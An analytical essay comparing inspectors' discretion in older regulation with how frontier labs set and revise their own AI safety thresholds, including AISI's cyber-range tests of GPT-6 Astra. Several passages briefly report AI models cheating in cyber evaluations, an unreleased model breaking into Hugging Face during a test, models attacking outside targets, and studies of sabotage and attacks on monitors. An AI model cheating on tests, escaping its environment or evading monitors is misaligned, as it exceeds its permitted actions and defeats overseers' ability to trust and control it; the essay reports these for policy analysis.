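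American agencies tried to give field inspectors less discretion. One passage in *Going by the Book* presents the workplace safety agency's argument for this. Workplaces vary so much that a manual with an exact rule for every hazard would be too big to carry. The agency therefore writes simpler, standard rules and accepts that some will demand too much of some firms. Those firms can apply for an exemption, but inspectors cannot grant one on the spot, because that power would expose them to manipulation, bribery and perhaps intimidation.

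Bardach and Kagan prefer flexibility because rigid officials may waste a firm's money on precautions that protect nobody, while this defence of uniform rules is based on the fear that flexible officials may give in to the firm. According to Reiss, though, the two systems were more alike in practice than on paper. American inspectors negotiated too, but only over when and how firms would meet a published rule. English officers could also negotiate the standard itself, but past decisions limited them because firms could compare their terms. Over time, a fairly clear standard emerged from the cases.

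### How conversation gives rules their meaning

Standards that emerge from cases depend on what officials and firms say to each other about those cases. *Regulatory Conversations* (Black, 2002) studies this talk in its own right, using discourse analysis, a loose body of theory about how people use language and what effects that use has. A regulatory conversation is any exchange among the people involved in regulation, such as an inspector's discussion with a plant manager.

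Suppose a rule requires a "suitable" guard on a machine, and the inspector has to judge what is suitable. The inspector tells one factory that a particular guard is suitable, the factory's safety manager tells others, and colleagues at the inspectorate start giving the same answer. Eventually everyone in the trade knows what "suitable" means, although nobody has changed the rule. Black calls people who share such a reading an interpretive community. A court outside that community may read the word differently, which helps explain why officers were reluctant to prosecute.

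Even detailed rules need interpretation, because someone has to decide whether a rule covers the case at hand. Having many detailed rules can also give inspectors more discretion, because they cannot enforce every rule.

The article examines five claims from discourse analysis:

- The meaning of language varies with its context, and shared ways of speaking help people to act together.
- Communication gives people identities, which in turn affect what they do.
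- Language frames how people think and what they count as knowledge.
- Language is bound up with power, and can turn one group's outlook into the accepted one.
- Meaning, thought, knowledge and power all remain open to challenge.

The claim about identity fits what Hawkins and Hutter saw. Once inspectors call a firm "responsible", they are more likely to read its next breach as an accident. If the claim about power is right, a standard will reflect the concerns of whoever takes part in the conversation. A firm that speaks to its inspector every week can influence what "suitable" comes to mean in a way that a neighbour who never meets the inspector cannot.

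People outside an inspectorate can change how it applies a rule. In January 2010, a New York City health inspector watched a bartender at the Pegu Club add raw egg white to a drink. The inspector judged the menu's warning about raw egg insufficient and cited the bar. Bartenders and a food writer protested, and the health department overruled the inspector. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, and Becky Elias, who managed food inspection in the Seattle area, recount the episode and quote only opponents of the citation. Even afterwards, a bartender in Virginia was not entirely sure what the law was.

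Black's article offers a way of looking at regulation but does not test how often talk changes a standard. *Regulatory Interpretation* (2010) compares the conversational view with a rival "constructive" view, based on the work of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that interpreters should look for the reading that best justifies a practice. On the constructive view, an inspectorate and an industry could agree on what a rule requires and still be wrong.

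### How often inspectors disagree

If rules get their meaning from conversation, inspectors who work alone should come to read them differently from one another. Ho and Elias tested this starting in 2014 in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. They randomly assigned half of the county's food safety inspectors to peer review for 16 weeks. One day a week, each visited restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately and then compared their scores. The other half of the inspectors worked as before.

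The paired inspectors cited major items differently in about 60% of inspections, although both had seen the same conditions. In one restaurant, two inspectors watched staff prepare Caesar dressing with raw eggs and could not agree on whether it was a violation.

Inspectors issued different citations partly because they rated the size of a risk differently. But *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reported that even inspectors who agreed a practice was dangerous could disagree about whether to write it up. One restaurant owner said that some inspectors gave only spoken advice for problems that others would record.

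The peer review group met weekly to discuss the items that caused the most confusion, and the county wrote guidance on them. When they inspected alone, inspectors in the group recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the control group. The increase came mainly from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations, so the group also became more consistent. Ho published the full results in 2017, analyzing more than 28,000 inspections. The county made peer review permanent.

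The randomized trial is good evidence that peer review changed how inspectors behaved. It is weaker evidence that they became more accurate, because two inspectors can agree and both be wrong. Ho and Elias found that substantial differences remained after the trial.

The county's next reform required restaurants to display a rating based on their inspections. The county introduced the ratings in phases so that researchers could compare areas. Independent contractors observed how restaurants handled food, without giving the owners a report. After 18 months, the researchers found no appreciable effect on illness or on the risks the contractors recorded, but the county's inspectors were citing fewer critical violations. Ho and Elias concluded that the ratings had made inspectors less strict. Inspectors may have hesitated to write down a finding once it could drive away a restaurant's customers.

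Large differences also appear where the stakes are higher. According to Ho and Elias, some American nuclear inspectors detect fewer than 10% of violations and others more than 60%. Among immigration judges in New York, asylum grant rates ranged from 6% to 91%, even though the court assigned cases without regard to their merits. The nuclear figures show that inspectors miss violations as well as disagree about them, so a clean report may depend as much on the inspector as on the plant.

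### Whether discretion improves enforcement

Taking choices away from inspectors can have a serious drawback, even though inconsistency seems to be a good reason to do it. In the best-known experiment on this, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the rate of inspections for a treatment group of industrial plants and assigned the extra visits at random, so that officials could not choose where to make them. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen themselves.

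The treatment changed two things at once, because plants got more inspections and officials had no choice over the extra ones. To separate the effects, the researchers modeled the decisions of a regulator that has imperfect information about how dirty each plant is and chooses inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. They estimated the model's key quantities from the experiment. They found that the regulator concentrated its discretionary inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten a year, while half of the plants got fewer than one. In simulations, the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

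That threefold figure depends on the model's assumption that officials want to reduce pollution. It would not apply to a regulator that steered inspectors away from powerful firms. The finding that officials' own visits caught more extreme polluters does not rely on this assumption, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

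American evidence on workplace safety also shows that the choice of sites matters, but it suggests that officials could choose better. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* found that inspections the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had assigned at random led to 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the next five years. The paper then used machine learning to predict where a visit would help most. It estimated that the agency could have prevented 66% more injuries at the places it inspected, at no extra cost, by using those predictions to choose sites.

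Discretion over penalties may also help. Kang and Silveira studied water pollution enforcement in California, where similar-looking violations drew different punishments. They estimated that most of the variation reflected polluters' compliance costs rather than officials' own preferences. If officials had to punish similar violations alike, enforcement would cost more and some of the polluters that did the most harm would comply less. This result also comes from a model, but it is a reason not to assume that every inconsistency is arbitrary.

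The studies from Gujarat and California concern where officials look and how severely they punish, while the disagreements in King County were over whether a condition was a violation. An agency could therefore let its officials choose which sites to visit but require them to compare how they interpret the rules. King County had its inspectors compare interpretations and still left the final judgement to them.

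### What to expect when officials negotiate case by case

Black warned against generalising too far from these studies, most of which follow individual inspectors who visit many sites. Regulators that work in teams may behave differently. Still, the studies give some reason to expect the following wherever an official and a firm decide together what is adequate.

The standard inspectors apply in practice will follow what firms can afford to do. It will also depend on past cases, because officials have to justify treating one firm differently from another. Someone who reads only the published rule will not know what firms have to do. Where there are few firms, an early concession should carry more weight, because later negotiators have few other cases to compare it with.

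A firm's reputation will affect how officials interpret its failures. Firms that answer questions promptly and spend money on safety will tend to get more time and more benefit of the doubt. This is sensible if past conduct predicts future conduct, but an official may mistake a firm's helpfulness for evidence that its product is safe. Large firms have an extra advantage because officials depend on them for information about complex operations and expect to get more of it by cooperating.

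In 1986, Peter Grabosky and John Braithwaite tested the idea that frequent contact makes enforcement less formal, using Australian agencies. Agencies used fewer formal sanctions when they oversaw few firms, when those firms were similar and when inspectors met the same firms often. Agencies with more staff from the industry did not prosecute less, although Black notes that other researchers found that shared professional experience mattered. An agency that uses fewer sanctions is not necessarily accepting lower standards, since firms may fix problems without them.

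Officials with weak powers rely on persuasion, bluff or the powers of another body. AISI and CAISI are an extreme case, because neither can fine a lab or block a release. Bluff is unlikely to work on a frontier lab, whose lawyers know what powers a government tester has.

Different officials will reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and those who work alone may never learn that others disagree. The King County trial suggests that a fairly easy way to check is for two people to judge the same case separately before they discuss it. The county's experience with ratings suggests keeping a record of those first judgements, because officials may soften a finding once they know publishing it will hurt the firm.

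## Who decides what is safe enough for an AI model?

For most frontier models, the lab that built the model decides whether it is safe enough to release. The lab writes the standard, runs most of the tests, judges the results and chooses the protections. AISI and CAISI supply evidence and try to improve how labs test, but neither can block a release that worries it. A frontier lab can set its own limits and need not discuss them with anyone, whereas English river inspectors negotiated limits with each firm.

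### From test result to release decision

The British government encouraged labs to write these standards. Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, it urged them in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* to publish their safety policies so that others could see how they were carrying out their voluntary commitments. Later laws did not replace those policies. When OpenAI explained in May 2026 how its practices fitted new rules in California and the EU, it said its Preparedness Framework, its own frontier safety framework, was still the foundation for how it managed the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

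A framework links a test result to a decision in five steps:

1. The lab describes a risk scenario, such as someone using a model to break into a well-defended company.
2. It sets a capability threshold, which is what a model would have to be able to do for that scenario to become realistic.
3. It collects evidence of what the model can do, mostly from tests.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, or might have, the lab adds the protections that the framework attaches to that level.
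5. Someone with authority in the company signs off on the result.

An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared three labs' policies. The policies called for tests that bring out a model's full abilities, typically during training, before release, and after release. They also set conditions for halting development or release if the protections were too weak. The labs were vaguer about outside oversight, saying only that they intended to explore it.

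The company developing a model usually decides whether it is safe enough. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

These frameworks do affect what labs do. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites releases that crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the developers' own rules.

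OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows the steps in use. In early August, OpenAI announced that the unreleased model had done so well in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level, the higher of its two cyber thresholds. OpenAI paused work on Astra without waiting for proof and made new monitoring compulsory when training its most capable models, which required about 20% more computing, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The monitoring was partly a response to a different unreleased model, which had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework.

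OpenAI released Astra in September and rated it Critical. The rating called for stronger protections but did not rule out a release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also made Astra more cautious with accounts that the company considered risky. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of the attempts. OpenAI then had to judge whether the model was safe enough given the company's monitoring and other protections, and it did not need any outside body to agree.

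### Where labs draw the line for cyber attacks

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal. A hardened system is one whose owners have closed the common weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only the lower threshold, High. Under the 2025 framework, a model could reach High by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so a rating can depend on how well defended a tester thinks the target was.

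Two other labs approached the same risk differently in 2025. Under Google DeepMind's September framework, a model crossed the cyber threshold if it helped with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's May policy had no formal cyber threshold. It listed advanced cyber operations as an ability to investigate with experts, and Anthropic said it would consider restricting access to models with that ability.

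OpenAI's definition is the easiest of these to test, because evaluators can give a model a target and see whether it gets in. Google DeepMind's definition also requires someone to estimate who would use the model and how much damage they would do, which no hacking exercise can measure. That estimate is closer to what the public would want to know, but it leaves the lab more room for judgement. The US government's own cyber threshold, set under the June 2026 order, is classified, so outsiders cannot compare it with the labs' thresholds.

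### What AISI can influence

AISI has good reasons besides caution to refuse to certify models as safe. A test shows what a model did in one setting, but the safety of a release also depends on safeguards, monitoring and users, which can all change after the test ends. To certify a model, AISI would also need an official definition of acceptable risk, and Britain has none. If it issued certificates anyway, it would share the blame for releases it had no power to stop.

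AISI can still choose what to test, including dangers that a lab's framework doesn't cover. Its 2026 publications include a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research and another in which researchers attacked the monitors that frontier labs use internally. A lab may not have a threshold for either problem, but once AISI publishes a result, the lab's customers and critics can ask about it.

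AISI also tries to improve the evidence that labs collect for themselves. In February 2025, its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposed how developers and others should test protections against misuse. AISI can also influence how people interpret results. In July 2026, it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to read the record of a test before trusting the score.

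A lab sometimes has more control over the safety standard than the testing arrangements suggest. In 2025, for example, AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards against OpenAI's own definition of misuse.

On 12 October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, its broadest attempt so far to shape what labs do. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI argued that recent progress had outpaced several of the practices labs use to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. It set out the technical practices and controls it thought labs needed most urgently, and explained how it would develop them with companies and other technical bodies, including its American counterpart.

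AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hoped that good practice could later inform formal technical standards. AISI can influence labs this way, though slowly, because legislators and large customers often adopt technical standards. The labs also get an early say, since AISI is inviting them to help write the practices that a future standard may require of them.

AISI is doing similar work with other governments. In July 2026 a network of ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU, completed its first guidance on evaluating AI systems, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If several governments test the same way, a lab will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as the product of one institute's odd method.

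### Safety cases

Labs can use a threshold to decide when to worry, but it doesn't show why a model with a given set of protections is safe enough. AISI and some researchers have therefore promoted the safety case, a tool from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A case for a chatbot with filters and account bans would not cover the same model if someone stole its weights and ran it without those protections.

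A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not lead to unacceptable harm from cyber attacks", and divides it into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. One way to support the main claim is to argue that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. The evidence might be that it fails at tasks easier than a real attack, even when skilled testers try to get its best performance. A critic can then challenge a particular step in the argument, for example by showing that the testers gave up too early.

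If the model can do the dangerous thing, the developer can't argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability. The developer might instead argue that safeguards make misuse too difficult, or that monitoring would catch an attacker in time. Those claims need different evidence, because a test of the model's raw abilities doesn't show whether its filters work.

AISI has worked on both kinds of argument. In August 2024 it announced projects to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time, focusing on loss of control. That November it published a template for the part of a safety case that shows a system lacks offensive cyber abilities. In February 2025 it released papers on how safety cases could help developers implement their frameworks, and an example of a case based on misuse safeguards followed in May. AISI had also brought companies and researchers together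 at an invitation-only conference on safety frameworks. This work gave labs examples to copy but did not oblige them to submit safety cases to AISI.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a lab continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. This would move the argument about safety to a much earlier stage than release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability makes a model behave in complex new ways.

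A safety case makes a lab's reasoning easier to inspect, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open who defines "unacceptable". A nuclear regulator can reject an operator's safety case, but AISI can only criticise one from a lab.

### AISI's hardest network test

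On 1 December 2026 AISI published a test directly relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that evaluators build for a model to attack. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber defence.

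The hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the designers had left a weak path for the model to find. In Zero Energy they left none and followed many of the recommended practices for defending a network, so a model had to find a route they had not meant to leave open.

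AISI tested three OpenAI models on the range with their cyber safeguards switched off. It tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, days before OpenAI launched the model. It included GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three, as a comparison.

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
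| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

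A setup error made the test easier than AISI had planned by giving the models extra access at the start. The network also had no security team watching for intruders. For these reasons, and because the safeguards were off, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concluded that the result did not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. In June, the UK government had warned more generally that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use.

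The error weakens the result but does not fully explain it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures show that the extra access was not enough on its own. The evidence for a difference between the models is therefore stronger than the evidence that either Astra model could have broken into the network as AISI designed it.

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met its Critical threshold. The test fits the second part of OpenAI's definition fairly well, because the models attacked a hardened network from start to finish without human help or a planted route. But the network had no active defenders, so whether it counts as a "hardened target" is a matter of judgement. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra around the time of its release, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems,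 but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

Irregular and AISI used different tests, so their findings do not contradict each other. But someone with only Irregular's report could reasonably have argued for a rating below Critical. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, and AISI's later evidence supported that choice.

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, applied it to its own models and decided to release them. AISI designed and ran the network test with help from SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI published its report about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale and about three months after GPT-6 Astra did. The public and network defenders could learn from the report how capable the models were, but it came too late for outsiders to use in arguing against either release. AISI may have given OpenAI its findings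 on GPT-6.2 Astra privately before the launch, but OpenAI would still have decided what to do about them.

### Should a lab write its own test?

The first argument for leaving thresholds to the labs is that their staff have watched the model through training, know which prompts bring out its abilities and can change its safeguards quickly. The science is also young. In *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier labs, calls the measurement of AI safety "relatively immature" and warns that deciding what to evaluate or how to analyse the results is rarely straightforward. A legal limit based on today's tests could soon be useless, because a law is usually slower to change than a test. The first time AISI used it, even Zero Energy no longer separated the best models from each other, at least by whether they got in.

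Labs may welcome government involvement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments.

Critics object that a firm should not write its own safety test, especially when a strict one would delay its product. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of British members of Parliament, made this case in *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee praised AISI's work but identified ten gaps in the British system. The first was that nobody had defined which harms and risks were acceptable. Others included the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of any power to restrict or halt a release. The committee wanted government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept and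 which safeguards to require.

Much of this dispute comes from treating two questions as one: what a model can do, and how much danger the public should bear in return for a useful product. The first is technical, and the labs' knowledge is a strong argument for involving them closely in answering it. Knowing how a model works gives a company no special insight into the second, and the people who would suffer from an attack take no part in the company's decision to release the model.

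The Astra models also complicate the critics' case, because OpenAI put them in its most dangerous cyber category, Critical. A company that always bent its tests to suit sales would have avoided that rating. The conflict of interest may matter more at the next step, when the company decides which protections a Critical model needs and whether it has provided them. AISI ran its network test with the safeguards off, so the test did not check that decision.

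The test also did not show what happens when the two sides disagree, because AISI and OpenAI reached the same conclusion. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. If AISI had rated a model Critical and its developer had rated it High, the developer's rating would have decided which protections applied.

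## Do accepted safety limits loosen over time?

Safety limits can loosen when an organisation departs slightly from them without harm and starts to treat the departure as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in her work on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The history of frontier safety frameworks partly fits this account. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up some of their firmest promises between 2023 and 2026, but they also added new thresholds and reviews, and both held back models when they thought their protections were too weak.

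### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The company Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The primary ring had to keep hot gas inside, and the secondary ring was a backup. Each was about 0.28 inch thick. Engineers had not expected gas to reach the rings at all, so any burn damage was a departure from the design. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, traced the damage flight by flight. These were some of the main steps:

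| Launch | Damage found afterwards | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had worn away 0.053 inch of a primary ring | Engineers blamed defects in the protective putty and changed how they applied it |
| February 1984 | Wear of about 0.04 inch in two joints | Analysis put the worst possible wear at 0.090 inch. A test ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed, so flights continued |
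| January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Gas had passed the primary rings in two joints | Thiokol judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inch and never sealed, and its backup lost 0.032 inch | NASA put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

Engineers repeatedly found damage they had not expected, looked for a cause and calculated a margin of safety. NASA then formally accepted the risk. That level of damage became the baseline for the next flight, so worse damage later looked only slightly beyond what was familiar. Even the wear of April 1985, almost twice the supposed maximum, had an explanation: the ring had failed to seal from the start, a better leak check would catch that, and the backup had held. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the repeated fixes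 seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, the forecast was for 22°F (−5.5°C), according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Thiokol's engineers warned that the cold could harm the seals but did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. They were also objecting to a risk that they and their colleagues had already accepted several times.

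After ten years of work on the documents, Vaughan (1996) concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the managers had followed NASA's procedures and that each decision had looked reasonable to the people who made it. She called this process the "normalization of deviance". Her account contradicts the usual story, in which managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode the engineers, and it doesn't fit the "amoral calculators" that some researchers on inspection describe. If she is right, penalties do little to prevent the normalization of deviance, because people who don't think they are breaking a rule have no reason to fear punishment. She developed this doubt about deterrence in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*.

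NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, after a piece of foam struck it during launch. Foam had been coming off for years. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a large piece of foam and discounted foam as the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan thought the same could have been said of O-ring damage before 1986.

Two accidents at one agency cannot show how often gradually loosening a safety limit ends in disaster. Researchers study the cases that went wrong, and many organisations must have relaxed a limit without harm. Vaughan's work is stronger evidence of how drift happens than of how common it is.

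### Why NASA's safety units did not stop it

In a 1990 article, Vaughan attributed the weakness of NASA's safety regulators to autonomy and interdependence. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, was autonomous, and its members were free to criticise NASA. But they worked part-time and knew mostly what NASA showed them.

NASA's internal safety staff were closer to the work, but they depended on the agency for their budgets, careers and information. The Rogers Commission found that safety offices at two NASA centres answered to the managers whose work they checked, and that staff cuts had weakened them further. The safety staff also relied largely on the engineers' analyses, so they had little basis for a different conclusion. Nobody invited a safety official to the conference call the night before the Challenger launch.

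Labs have internal posts with a similar weakness. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its frontier safety framework, a Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and proposes changes to it. The officer and the chief executive also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. AISI, which sees unreleased models only with a lab's consent, is more like the outside panel.

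### Does each new model become the baseline for the next?

Vaughan's account, applied to AI, predicts that labs and evaluators will compare each model with the last one released. If that model caused no disaster, a slightly riskier one will seem acceptable and will then become the baseline for the next.

Labs often compare a new model's safety with that of an earlier one. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach. Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra improved on Sol in that test, but this does not establish that it was safe enough. In AISI's own simulation, Astra attacked outside targets in some runs.

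Comparing a new model with an earlier one can also reduce testing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document based mainly on the EU's code of practice, exempts developers from giving outside evaluators access to models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The exemption saves effort on trivial updates. But after a long chain of comparisons, the newest model could differ greatly from the one that evaluators last examined in full, unless the developer always compares new models with that one.

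Outsiders cannot directly check whether the risk accepted at each release has grown, because they have no common measure of risk across models. A rise in dangerous abilities alone does not prove that accepted risk has grown, since safeguards have improved too. The frameworks are easier to track, because the labs publish them and say what they have changed.

### How the labs revised their frameworks

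By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework. METR found that all twelve frameworks provided for their own revision, while nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Anthropic's and OpenAI's have the longest histories. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's policy, Anthropic's list of versions, and OpenAI's announcements. Each verdict compares a change with the commitment it replaced.

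| Version | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessment due after six months of improvements to a model, instead of three | Loosened |
| | Replaced a fixed sixfold safety margin in testing with informal estimates | Loosened |
| | Added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and more internal review | Tightened |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tightened |
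| | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosened |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Allowed release of "High" models with sufficient safeguards | Partly loosened |
| | Allowed weaker requirements if a rival releases a similar model | Loosened |
| | Moved manipulation risks out of the framework and into its terms of service | Loosened |
| | Gave more attention to misaligned models inside the company | Tightened |
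| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security must stop | Loosened |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced its promise to pause with one that depends on competitors | Loosened |
| | Required regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Tightened |
| Anthropic 3.1, April 2026 | Defined the AI research threshold more exactly and confirmed that it may pause voluntarily | Clarified |
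| Anthropic 3.2, April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger better | Direction unclear |

One of the clarifications, about Anthropic's research threshold, was somewhat substantive. Readers could have taken the threshold to mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of AI progress. Anthropic chose the second meaning, which sets a threshold that a model would probably reach later.

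Anthropic's 2024 revision most closely resembles the sequence at NASA. The company had reviewed its first year under the policy and found several shortfalls, including a round of tests finished three days late and tests in one area that were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk minimal in each case, then rewrote both rules. It cited the quality of testing, saying that a three-month cycle rushed the staff and that nobody could yet predict abilities well enough to justify an exact margin. A late test is not in itself a sign of danger, as a ring that failed to seal was. Anthropic also published the shortfalls, so critics could judge its reasons.

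OpenAI's 2025 change to its release limit was smaller than it looks. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". But the first version of its Preparedness Framework, issued as a beta (OpenAI, 2023), applied that limit to the risk left after safeguards, whereas the 2025 ratings describe what a model can do before safeguards. A model rated High in 2025 could therefore be no riskier to the public than one rated medium in 2023. OpenAI did replace the fixed limit on the risk left after safeguards with a judgement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards. A critic's review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but complained that it "isn't much of a commitment"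 because it set no level of assurance for safeguards.

The largest loosening was Anthropic's in February 2026. Its first policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy promises a delay in two situations. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its close competitors can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs.

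Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, test results had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Second, the US government had little interest in regulation. Third, one company might not be able to build the strongest protections alone. The policy adds that if a careful lab paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

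People disagreed over how much Anthropic had promised. The employee who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding promise. In a LessWrong reply to the post, a critic said the old text read as unconditional, which made the change "massive". The critic has the better case on what readers could fairly have expected, because a right to revise a promise, unlike a condition written into it, gives them no way to know when it will lapse.

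In the table, the labs mostly loosened limits on their own conduct, such as margins, deadlines and the promise to pause. Much of the tightening concerned what they must report and who reviews it. Both labs also began to measure risk partly against their rivals, whereas Vaughan's account suggests a lab would use its own last model as the baseline. When labs measure risk against each other's models, one company's risky release can lower the standard for the rest.

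### When the labs became stricter

Several decisions have moved toward more caution, which drift alone would not explain. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse, known as ASL-3, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the relevant threshold. NASA, by contrast, had treated uncertain evidence as a reason to fly. The next month OpenAI set out stronger safeguards as its models approached its High threshold for biology. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but found that judgement too subjective to rely on and published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

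The labs were stricter still in the summer of 2026, after models had got out of test environments. Constantin reported that OpenAI had underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, and so had not been monitoring it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August under new security rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after incidents of its own. These pauses were costly, but organisations often tighten up after an accident, as NASA did after *Challenger*, though it still lost *Columbia*.

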